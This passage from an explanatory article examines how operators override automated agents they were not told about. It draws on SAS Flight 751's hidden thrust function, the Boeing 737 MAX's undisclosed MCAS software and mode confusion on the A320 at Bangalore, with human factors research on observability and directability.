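# Overriding an automated agent that operators were not told about

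## What does an operator need to know to override an automated agent?

To override an automated system is to correct, counter or stop it while it runs. Aircraft, cars, factories and office software all contain components that act on their own, and the organisations that use them usually make someone responsible for stepping in when a component does the wrong thing. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined that job for decades, mostly in cockpits. The operator needs a working control and also needs to know that there is something to override.

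Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) Flight 751 left Stockholm for Copenhagen on 27 December 1991 with clear ice on its wings that ground staff had missed. According to the Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993), the ice came loose at liftoff, went into the two rear-mounted engines and damaged their fans. About 25 seconds later, the right engine began to surge, meaning that the air inside it reversed direction in violent bursts, which the crew felt as bangs and jerks. Reducing power normally stops a surge. The captain pulled the right throttle lever back somewhat, but the surging continued, and the engine failed 51 seconds after the first surge. The left engine failed two seconds later. The aircraft came down in a field and broke into three pieces, but all 129 people on board survived.

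The pilots did not know that the aircraft had a function later named Automatic Thrust Restoration. It was designed to raise the power of one engine if the other failed after takeoff. It worked through the autothrottle, which moves both throttle levers together, so it also raised the power of the engine that was surging. It activated one second after the first surge and had pushed the captain's lever forward by about 7% of its full travel before he pulled it back by about 10%. The net reduction was therefore 3%, and the lever began to advance again as soon as he let go. A switch on either throttle lever would have disconnected the autothrottle at once. The captain had his hand on the right lever, but he had no reason to press the switch because nobody at SAS knew that the function existed.

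The Board of Accident Investigation attributed the accident to the airline's inadequate routines for removing ice. It listed the thrust function as a contributory cause, along with the pilots' lack of training in engine surges, and could not establish whether the captain's full 10% would have saved the engine. The case shows, second by second, how ignorance of an automated function undermines an attempt to intervene, but it does not show that this ignorance caused the crash.

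The captain was the *operator*, the person whose job is to supervise a system and to correct or stop it. The thrust function was an *embedded agent*, an automated agent built into a larger system and able to act without a new command from the operator. An agent's *authority* is what it is permitted and able to do on its own, including how far and how often it can act and with whose access. An *override* is any action by the operator that corrects, counters or stops the agent. The operator's *mental model* is their picture of what the system contains, what it is doing and what it will do next. The captain's mental model contained two engines, two levers and an autothrottle that held the levers still during the initial climb, which it did until the first surge.

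### Three gaps in knowledge

An operator may not know that an agent exists. Suppose a timer in the meter cupboard cuts the power to a hall heater every midnight. A tenant who finds the heater cold each morning may change the fuse and then call an electrician, because nothing about the heater points to the timer. Ignorance of this kind was also involved in the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Barshi, Degani and colleagues write in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the crews could not overcome the effects of an automatic control system.

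An operator may know that the agent exists but be wrong about what it has the authority to do. Most people know that their email has a spam filter that moves suspect messages to a separate folder. Fewer know that many services also delete the messages in that folder after some weeks, so a person who plans to check it at the end of the quarter can lose messages they needed.

An operator also needs to know what the agent is doing at the moment. Nearly everyone with a phone knows about autocorrect and what it can do, but someone looking at the keys while typing a surname may send the message before noticing that the software has replaced the name. Pilots have a similar problem, called mode confusion, when they believe the system is in one mode and it is in another.

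An operator who does not know that an agent exists also does not know what it may do or what it is doing now. An operator who knows it exists may still lack either of the other two kinds of knowledge, and the remedy depends on which is missing. A manual or a training course can teach operators in advance that an agent exists and what it may do, but a pilot at 2,000 feet cannot learn from a manual that the throttle levers are moving right now.

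Regulators can also be unaware of what an automated agent has the authority to do. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the thrust function, it did not foresee that an engine surge could trigger the function, which would then send more power to the surging engine. The FAA learned of the risk from this accident.

### The steps of an override

A successful override takes five steps. The operator notices that something is wrong, traces it to the agent, finds a control that reaches the agent, uses that control in time, and confirms that the agent has stopped. (A paper from HFES, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, divides the whole job of supervising automation into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. The five steps spell out the monitoring, diagnosing and intervening.)

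Operators have the most trouble noticing a problem when they cannot tell that the agent is acting. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarizes a series of studies of airline pilots. Crews generally discovered a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than by reading the displays about the automation. By then, some of the time for recovery has gone. The crew of Flight 751 never noticed the levers advancing, although they noticed the surging immediately.

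An operator who does not know that an agent is there cannot trace a problem to it. They will find another cause, which may well be real. The first officer correctly suspected a compressor stall, which explained everything the crew could feel, so they had no reason to look for a second cause. An operator who knows about the agent but wrongly believes that it has no authority over the affected system will also rule it out.

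An operator also needs to know which control to use. Knowing an agent's authority includes knowing which commands override it and for how long. Pulling the lever overrode the autothrottle only until the pilot let go, whereas pressing the switch would have stopped it. For the first second or two, an operator might see no difference between the two.

An operator who knows about the automation may still run out of time to override it. In a simulator trial for the inquiry, just reaching the first action on the emergency checklist took about as long as the two engines had lasted. SAS had not trained its pilots for surges, and the checklist had no surge item for them to memorize. A crew who knew all about the thrust function might still have lost both engines. Woods and Sarter's escalation principle is that trouble demands more monitoring, communication and thinking from people as it gets worse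 and moves faster. Any extra work that an awkward machine creates therefore comes when the operator has the least attention to spare.

An operator cannot confirm that an override has worked without being able to see whether the agent is still acting. The captain felt the lever come back under his hand, as it would have if the override had worked. To find out that it hadn't, he would have had to look at the lever again some seconds later, when he was flying a shaking aircraft through cloud.

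These gaps cause problems at different points. An operator who does not know that an agent exists cannot get past the second step, however good the controls are. An operator who misjudges the agent's authority may reach the third step but choose a control that works only briefly. An operator who knows about the agent and its authority but cannot see it acting will tend to start the override late and stop early.

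### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

Pilots told Woods and Sarter about cockpit automation that was strong, sometimes silent, and difficult to direct when time was short. Their complaints were questions: what is it doing now, why did it do that, how do I stop it? Woods and Sarter call the resulting events automation surprises, in which automation does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did expect. They found the danger greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

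Flight 751 met all three. The third needs explaining, because the cockpit did contain the information. When the thrust function cut in, a small text display changed from "CLMP" to "EPR G/A", the light behind one button went out and the light behind another came on, and the levers moved. The function had no indicator light of its own, although a related system on the same aircraft, which increased fuel flow after an engine failure, did.

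Woods and Sarter would say that the data were available but observability was low. By observability they mean how easily an operator can work out from the data what an agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. They judge a display by whether it helps people notice more than they were already looking for. The text display on Flight 751 could inform only a pilot who knew the code and happened to be looking, and the Board thought that pilots who had known of the function would have had a better chance of spotting the change. Woods and Sarter judged that telling crews to watch such displays more closely does not generally work. They wanted displays that show changes as they happen, show what should come next, and let a pilot pick up anything abnormal at a glance.

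SAS had two manuals that described the thrust function, one of them under a heading about cutting thrust to reduce noise, a procedure SAS did not use. The Board held that the airline should have studied the manuals carefully enough to find the function and train its pilots in it. That is a fair judgement of the airline. But Woods and Sarter say that reviewers who already know the outcome typically remark that all the necessary data was available, and a description filed under a procedure nobody uses is barely available.

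Operators need to be able to see what the agent is doing (observability) and to redirect or stop it easily (directability). *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) treats these as the two basic properties that designers must build into an automated agent from the beginning. Either one achieves little without the other. Woods and Sarter point out that an operator who can see what the machine is getting wrong, but can influence it only by taking over completely, is not much better off. They regard all-or-nothing takeover as a poor arrangement in general, because the human inherits a deteriorating situation and loses the machine's help at the same moment.

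That standard may be too high for the narrower purpose of an override. The captain of Flight 751 needed a clean disconnection, and after the accident the FAA made disconnecting the autothrottle the first step in its instructions for an engine surge during takeoff. The Board also wanted airlines that did not use the noise procedure to be able to deactivate the thrust function altogether. Redirecting an agent matters more when the operator still needs most of what it does.

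FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the agency's human factors standard, advises that an automated system keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, and allow manual override. Users need this information even when the automation is working properly. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main task of human factors is to specify how an interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, including when the automation performs as designed and an accident or incident still follows. The thrust function on Flight 751 is one such case.

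Breakdowns between crews and automation occasionally occur in ordinary operations, but Woods and Sarter report that most have no significant consequences, largely because skilled people work around the machine's defects. These breakdowns become dangerous when combined with factors such as fatigue, an unfamiliar situation or a late handover.

### Levels of automation and what the human learns

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, contains the best-known scale for grading automation, which has ten levels. At level 1 the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. The computer lists options at level 2, suggests one at level 3 and selects one at level 4, and the human remains free to ignore it at all three levels. From level 5 upwards the computer carries out the action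 itself.

| Level | What the computer does | What the human learns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The proposal, before anything happens |
| 6 | Selects an action and carries it out unless the human stops it | The plan, in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job | What it did, in every case |
| 8 | Does the whole job | What it did, if the human asks |
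| 9 | Does the whole job | What it did, if the computer decides to report it |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job and, if so, does it | What it did, if the computer decides to report it |

The machine does the same work at levels 7, 8 and 9, and only its reporting to the human differs. Level 6 is the last level at which the human is sure to hear of an action early enough to prevent it. A good part of what the scale ranks as more automation is therefore a loss of information for the human.

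Level 8 also assumes that the human knows there is something to ask about. On Flight 751, a pilot trained on the thrust function could have found the answer by looking at the right display, roughly as level 8 describes. The pilots on board did not know about the function, so the same equipment was effectively no help to them. The scale rates only the machine, and none of its levels take into account whether the human knows that the machine is there.

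In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) raise two other objections to the scale: one system performs many functions at once, each with its own division of labour between human and computer, and it is not always clear which of two actions counts as the higher level. They cite a task force of the US Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon, which recommended that the military abandon the debate over how to define such levels. These are good reasons not to plan a development programme around the scale, but they don't apply to its right-hand column, which is the most relevant column for anyone who may have to stop the machine.

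The evidence so far concerns fixed automation, which Bradshaw and colleagues describe as mostly competent only for fixed tasks and goals. AI agents choose their actions more freely, so an operator has more to learn about what such an agent may do and is less likely to find all of it written down.

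## What happened when Boeing did not tell pilots about an automatic control system?

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an unknown function helped cause the trouble, whereas the unknown thrust function on Flight 751 worked against a crew who were already in trouble. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software in the 737 MAX's flight control computer that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and all 157 people on board died. On both flights, false readings from a sensor had set off MCAS.

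Most of the evidence about what Boeing disclosed comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation that gathered about 600,000 pages of records. The Committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is openly critical of Boeing, so its judgements deserve more caution than the emails and test records it reproduces.

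### How MCAS worked

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an airliner's tail. Pilots tilt it to trim the aircraft, which means making the aircraft fly steadily without constant pressure on the control column. The column moves the elevator, a hinged surface along the stabilizer's rear edge. If the stabilizer tilts far enough, it overpowers the elevator, and pulling on the column no longer raises the nose.

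Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines changed how the aircraft handled. It wanted larger, more efficient engines on a 1960s airframe that sat close to the ground, so it mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing, engine thrust now tended to pitch the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken instead of changing smoothly. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these proved unsatisfactory, so it turned to software.

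In the version that airlines flew, MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, alternating between them from flight to flight. When the reading passed a threshold that depended on airspeed and altitude, MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down for up to ten seconds and by up to 2.5 degrees. The pilot could stop and reverse the movement with the electric trim switches. Five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS would tilt the stabilizer again if the sensor still showed a high angle. Only a pair of cutout switches, which disconnected the electric trim, would end the cycle.

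Repeated activations were dangerous, according to the FAA's (2020) review of the aircraft, because each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, and any press of the trim switches, however short, reset the cycle. If MCAS tilts the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees and a busy pilot reverses only 2 degrees each time, the aircraft is half a degree out of trim after one cycle and two degrees after four. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations with no response from the pilot.

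Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, a failure they already knew, in which the trim motor suddenly drives the stabilizer towards its limit. But MCAS moved the stabilizer for a few seconds and stopped, and it also stopped when the pilot pressed the trim switches. The last step of an override is confirming that the agent has stopped. A pilot who had just brought the nose back up could easily get this wrong, because MCAS paused for five seconds before it could activate again.

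Pilots also had a harmless explanation for a stabilizer that moved by itself. Both the MAX and the previous generation of 737 have a Speed Trim System, which adjusts the stabilizer automatically during manual flight as the airspeed changes. The Indonesian investigators thought a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster.

Boeing had already built a more restrained MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. It used at least two sensors, had limited power, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick. Pilots instinctively pull back when the plane's nose drops unexpectedly, so a tanker pilot who had never heard of MCAS would probably have overridden it. Overriding MCAS on the MAX required a less obvious action, so its pilots had more need to know about the system.

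### How MCAS dropped out of the manual

An early design included an MCAS light on the flight control panel, which a Boeing memo from 8 November 2012 showed in a mock-up. The light would have come on if MCAS *failed* to activate. On the two accident flights MCAS was activating repeatedly, so the light would presumably have stayed dark. It would not have worked as an announcement, a message telling the operator that an agent is acting. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argues that it would at least have made pilots aware that the aircraft had MCAS. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, testified that Boeing deleted the light because the warning light for Speed Trim failures covered the same function.

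Boeing staff were still discussing how to alert pilots to an MCAS failure in May 2014. An email summarizing one meeting listed the failure as minor if the cockpit showed the crew an alert and as major if it did not. The email also included a question about whether Boeing could leave out the alert anyway: "after all, what would the crew do?" That question is hard to reconcile with the ratings, because an alert can make a failure less serious only if the crew can act on it. The email does not show how Boeing rated MCAS activating when it should not have.

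By then, Boeing employees had agreed on how to describe MCAS outside the company. In May 2013, they recorded a problem in an internal compliance database, writing that "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" because it meant changes to manuals, training and maintenance. They considered dropping the name MCAS. According to the minutes, which one of them emailed on 7 June, they decided to keep the name internally and describe MCAS externally as an addition to Speed Trim, because emphasizing that it was a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorized to do certification work for the FAA agreed to the plan.

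The training mattered commercially. The FAA grades the extra training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft from level A, which requires only reading, to level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing designed the MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 would need no more than level B, which can consist of lectures or a computer course. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, wrote to senior colleagues in May 2013 that the training should take 16 hours or less. He listed an autopilot change that was needed because of MCAS as one of the risks to that goal.

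Some airlines heard about MCAS. In July 2014, Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot, and a colleague gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page training presentation with two slides on it. The slides described a function that operated near a stall, outside normal flight, and moved the trim wheel by a small amount. This matched the design at the time, when MCAS could tilt the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees and needed both a high G-force and a high angle of attack to activate. The information did not reach Southwest's pilots.

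Boeing then greatly increased MCAS's authority because its test pilots had found that the MAX handled poorly when approaching a stall at lower speeds. At about 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at those speeds and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit. At 11:16 a.m., Forkner emailed the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the crew operations manual and training material. He called it "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and wrote that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The Committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. In January 2017, he also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from its list of differences between the two generations of 737.

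Most MAX pilots therefore did not know that MCAS existed, and several people who did know were wrong about its authority. Teal told the Committee that when he approved the design, he did not know that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the FAA's technical staff would not have learned about MCAS's inputs and the limits of its authority from Boeing's certification documents. If the 2014 slides had stayed in the training material, pilots would have known that MCAS existed, but they would also have expected it to intervene rarely and gently. Disclosure, the information that operators receive before they use a system, has to change when the agent's authority changes.

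### Four seconds or ten

Boeing's safety case depended on how quickly pilots would react. In 2012, as part of the hazard assessment for MCAS, two Boeing test pilots faced a runaway stabilizer during a tight turn in a simulator. One, helped by good teamwork, recognized and countered it in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA uses that word for failures it expects to kill several people on board, or to kill or incapacitate a pilot, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

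Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing repeated the finding in six versions of an internal document that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, but that a reaction of more than ten seconds was catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from flying too fast. Boeing nevertheless rated the failure as hazardous, a less severe category, because it assumed that pilots were trained to recognize a runaway and would work as a team. The company could find no record of giving any version of the document to the FAA.

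There was little evidence that four seconds was "typical." Boeing had results from only two pilots, and one took more than twice as long. Both were test pilots assessing the same failure they had to recognize. The trial also took place more than three years before Boeing increased MCAS's authority.

The engineer who reported the results saw that the rating depended on what pilots knew. He asked his colleagues whether pilots with training and knowledge of the system would respond quickly enough to justify a hazardous rating, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not and rate the failure as catastrophic. Boeing kept the hazardous rating and later removed MCAS from the training material.

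FAA guidance presumed that pilots would recognize a runaway and complete the procedure within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the guidance on reaction times, and noted that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer to recognize and respond to a malfunction.

Pilots on the accident flights also faced several alerts while the stabilizer was moving. A false angle-of-attack reading could set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. It could also trigger warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, disconnect the autopilot and make the column harder to move. Boeing had considered an unwanted MCAS activation, but *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, criticized the company for not examining, in either its safety assessment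 or its simulator tests, how all these alerts together would affect a pilot's choice of which procedure to run first.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a 2016 dissertation by Michael Gillen of the University of North Dakota, who concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities after a startling event. MCAS could activate, pause and activate again within 30 seconds.

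Boeing's engineers came close to recognizing both problems in June 2016, after a test pilot noticed MCAS countering his attempts to trim the aircraft. One engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and eventually "find themselves in a large mistrim". Another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do on either accident flight. Participants in a review meeting on 22 June concluded that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to a faulty sensor, that MCAS was small in comparison and that no redesign was necessary. The NTSB later identified these other warnings, which had reassured the people at the meeting, as a source of extra workload for the crew.

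### Three flights with a false reading

The angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a refurbished replacement. Investigators said the repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had miscalibrated it and an airline mechanic had failed to catch the error after installing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Xtra said it disagreed with the FAA's findings against it, and that the FAA's action did not mean it was responsible for the accident.

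The aircraft first flew with this sensor on 28 October 2018, from Denpasar to Jakarta. MCAS activated, and the stick shaker ran continuously. The crew did not know about MCAS, but they used the runaway stabilizer checklist, which includes the cutout switches, and landed safely.

However, the crew's entry in the aircraft's log was incomplete, and mechanics did not fix the fault before the next flight, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator. The investigators' list of contributing factors, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, includes the crew's failure to record that the stick shaker had activated and that they had used the checklist. Neither the mechanics in Jakarta nor the next crew had that information. The earlier crew could have reported both facts without knowing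 about MCAS, but they could not have reported that MCAS was active.

An alert that compares the two angle-of-attack sensors might have led the mechanics to the cause. Boeing intended the alert to be standard on every MAX, but a software error had disabled it on more than 80% of them, including Lion Air's. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

Flight 610 took off the next morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. The investigators found that the crew could not manage the alerts, the repeated activations and the radio calls from air traffic control. They also found weaknesses in manual flying, use of checklists and communication between the pilots, which had already appeared in training. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarizes the report as concluding that Boeing was the catalyst,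 but that the accident would not have happened without other factors. The investigators listed nine.

On 6 November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning pilots that a false reading could cause nose-down trim for up to ten seconds at a time. Boeing said the trim could restart five seconds after pilots released the trim switches and would continue until they used the cutout switches, but it did not name MCAS. The FAA issued a similar directive the next day, after deleting a reference to MCAS from the draft. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that a name absent from the pilots' manuals could confuse them in an emergency, when recognizing a runaway stabilizer was more important than troubleshooting MCAS.

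Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the Committee that the directive was clearly insufficient. It left pilots with a poor mental model of MCAS, gave them a long list of symptoms that did not clearly identify the failure, and required no training. Her criticism is persuasive about recognizing the problem, but the bulletin was better on how to stop it, because a pilot who remembered it knew about the pause and which control would end the cycle. On 10 November, after many requests from airlines, Boeing sent them a description that named MCAS, which was the first most MAX crews had heard of it.

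Flight 302 crashed four months later, after MCAS had activated four times. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, published in April 2019, shows that the crew did use the cutout switches. They then could not move the stabilizer back by hand while the aircraft was flying very fast with its engines still near takeoff power. Shortly before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, followed by a final nose-down command. The trim inputs suggest that the crew had reconnected the system.

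| Flight | What Boeing had told MAX crews | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Nothing about MCAS | Used the runaway stabilizer checklist | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Nothing about MCAS | Fought more than 20 activations | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | How MCAS behaved, and then its name in a message to airlines | Used the cutout switches, then apparently reconnected the electric trim | Crashed |

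The crew on 28 October overrode MCAS without knowing about it, so that knowledge was not necessary. Flight 302 shows that sending out information was not sufficient either. The only crew to land safely had been told nothing, but three flights with different crews, speeds and workloads cannot show that telling pilots made no difference. The NTSB compared the same three flights and found that the pilots responded differently on each and that none of the responses, including those on the flight that landed safely, matched Boeing's assumptions.

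Flight 302 is also better evidence about the effect of issuing a bulletin than about the effect of understanding MCAS. A bulletin helps only if pilots read it, remember it and connect it with what is happening in the cockpit, and nobody had required the crew to train for an MCAS failure. The flight therefore doesn't show how a crew that thoroughly understood MCAS would have done.

A crew that expected the nose to drop again in five seconds would probably have gained time, because they would have had a reason to reach for the cutout switches during the first pause, before the stabilizer had moved far and the aircraft had picked up speed. The Ethiopian crew found a control that stopped MCAS, but they used it too late to undo what MCAS had done.

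### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

Investigators disagree about how much the actions of Flight 302's crew contributed to the crash. The final report from Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, released on 23 December 2022, emphasized MCAS. Four days later, the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments, because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of the report. The NTSB objected that the investigation had given too little attention to human performance. In January, the NTSB (2023) released further comments on several findings.

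France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, which had analyzed the aircraft's recorders at the Ethiopians' request, also criticized the report. According to AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*, the critics thought a closer look at the crew's actions would have produced safety lessons beyond those from the failure of MCAS.

Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* treats it as long accepted that mistakes in design and certification set the stage for the crash, but reports that some people involved in the investigation believed pilot performance had played an even greater role. The NTSB's 2019 report does not settle the matter, because it concerned Boeing's assumptions and, as chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed when it was released, did not analyse the pilots' actions.

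This disagreement limits what anyone can learn from Flight 302 about disclosure. A full study of human performance would cover what the pilots had read about MCAS, what they noticed, and why they apparently reconnected the electric trim. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the crew had not been told enough, had not been trained enough, or faced an emergency that had become too difficult to manage.

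### Boeing's defence

Boeing argues that it did not hide MCAS. In September 2020, one of its lawyers wrote to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system by name and had described it as new. Boeing has also argued that pilots did not need the details. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, testified that the training material was meant to contain what pilots needed to fly the aircraft, and that Boeing did not want to add more information than was useful.

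The claim about regulators is largely true. The Committee accepts that Boeing told the FAA about MCAS and sometimes called it new. Boeing says it told regulators many times about the system's wider operating range and that FAA staff saw the redesigned MCAS in flight tests. An unfinished FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in Boeing's information but no breach of the rules.

The information Boeing gave the FAA about MCAS was poor, however. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS early on as a modification of Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not examine it closely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the details had reached disconnected groups within the FAA in fragments, and that Boeing had not updated some certification documents after the redesign. A regulator cannot override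 MCAS during a flight, so telling the FAA would have helped pilots only if the information had then reached them, and Boeing asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the pilots' manual.

The argument that pilots need a procedure rather than knowledge of every system is stronger. An airliner contains far more software than any pilot could memorize, and a single checklist for every kind of runaway can save the crew from having to make a difficult diagnosis. Boeing's engineers and pilots relied on this reasoning in 2016, when they decided that crews could handle repeated activations with techniques they already knew. The flight on 28 October supports their reasoning, because its crew used the procedure successfully without knowing about the system.

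But a checklist helps only if the crew recognize the problem it was written for. Endsley pointed out that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of a runaway stabilizer, which slowed the diagnosis. Boeing's account of the pilot's role also weakens its case. In November 2018, a Boeing official told the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots, that MCAS and a trained pilot were both parts of the system. Boeing was therefore relying on pilots to guard against an MCAS failure, although most of them did not know they had this role.

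The 2013 minutes are also awkward for Boeing because they list certification, training and cost as reasons, but not protecting pilots from unnecessary detail. Boeing correctly replies that the team decided to keep the name MCAS, but the same team recommended describing it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim. The Committee's staff concluded that it was difficult to know whether Boeing had intended to deceive anyone or had shown poor judgement.

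MAX pilots wanted to know about software that could take control away from them, not about every piece of software on the aircraft. Boeing was slow to accept this. In January 2019, it told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals remained valid, and it proposed giving pilots only level A training on the system. By October, Hamilton was telling the Committee that Boeing now understood pilots wanted more information and would add it to their manuals.

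### What the redesign changed

The FAA cleared a modified MAX to fly again in November 2020, shortly before Congress changed the certification law and prosecutors charged Boeing. The FAA had identified seven safety issues, and most of the changes to the plane reduced the need for pilots to override the automatic system.

MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors, with safeguards against activating on a false reading. When the angle rises too high, it can act only once until the angle has fallen again. It also stops moving the stabilizer while the elevator still has enough travel for the pilot to control the aircraft. A new monitor detects and stops erroneous stabilizer commands from the flight control computers. Airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before flying it again, and the repair instructions now include an independent final check for the kind of calibration error that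 Xtra missed.

The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. It did this instead of replacing Boeing's four seconds with a more realistic figure.

Pilots also received more information. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, and the new training covers erroneous stabilizer movements and the effects of a failed sensor. The alert that appears when the two sensors' readings disagree now works on every MAX. It helps pilots diagnose a problem, but it does not show that MCAS is moving the stabilizer. None of the FAA's seven items included such an indication.

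## Why do trained operators lose track of automation they know about?

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, but most cockpit automation is in the manual. Pilots train on it, use it on every flight and have a display that shows what it is doing. They still lose track of it, often because they are wrong about which mode it is in.

### Modes and mode confusion

A *mode* is a setting or state of a system that determines what effect an input or event has. The 5 key on an old mobile phone typed a digit in one mode and a letter in another, so a user had to know the mode to predict what the key would do.

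A typical airliner has about 25 modes for controlling thrust, direction and vertical movement, according to Rosenkrans's *Autoflight Audit* (2008). In one mode the autopilot holds a heading the pilot has set, and in another it follows a programmed route. Pilots select many of these modes on a panel below the windscreen, but the active modes appear as abbreviations on the main flight display. A pilot who checks only the panel sees the modes they selected, which may differ from the active ones. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a Boeing presentation on confusion about automation, lists this separation between panel and display among the reasons pilots might monitor the automation poorly.

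A pilot with *mode confusion* may have misread which mode is active, and so not know what the agent is doing now. The term also covers a pilot who reads the mode correctly but misjudges the agent's authority by expecting the wrong behaviour from that mode.

Automation can also change mode without a direct instruction from the operator, which is called an *indirect mode change*. An autopilot does this when it reaches a target altitude and levels off, or when it abandons a climb that would make the aircraft fly too slowly. In December 2007, a Boeing 737-700 flew through the wake of another aircraft while turning, and the turbulence made its guidance leave the mode that was steering to the assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed until an air traffic controller corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

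The crew's automation surprise came with that correction. Mode confusion can last a long time before it produces a surprise, and if nothing goes wrong, the operator may never notice it.

### An open descent at Bangalore

An Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore on 14 February 1990, killing 92 people. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) uses the accident to show how a routine input can trigger an indirect mode change.

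The aircraft had a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. This loses height quickly but is dangerous near the ground, because the autopilot does not apply the altitude limits that the crew have programmed. A pilot could select the mode deliberately by choosing a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. The aircraft would also enter the mode, even if the pilot did not pull the knob, when the pilot chose a lower altitude while the autopilot was levelling off at the previous one.

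| What the aircraft did | What the pilot apparently believed |
|---|---|
| Came within 200 feet of the selected altitude and began to level off, which put it in a mode called altitude acquisition | The aircraft had not reached that point |
| Switched to open descent when the pilot selected a lower altitude | The new altitude changed the target but not the mode |
| Kept the engines at idle and descended steeply to hold its speed | The automation was still controlling speed with the engines |
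| Continued down with too little time left for the engines to recover | About ten seconds before impact, the crew realized what had happened |

Sarter and Woods inferred most of the right-hand column from what the pilot did. They suggest that the pilot had no reason to watch the mode display closely because nothing about the input indicated that the mode would change. A few seconds earlier, the same turn of the knob would not have started an open descent. To predict what the knob would do, the pilot needed to know a fairly obscure rule and that the aircraft had just met its condition.

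### What pilots reported

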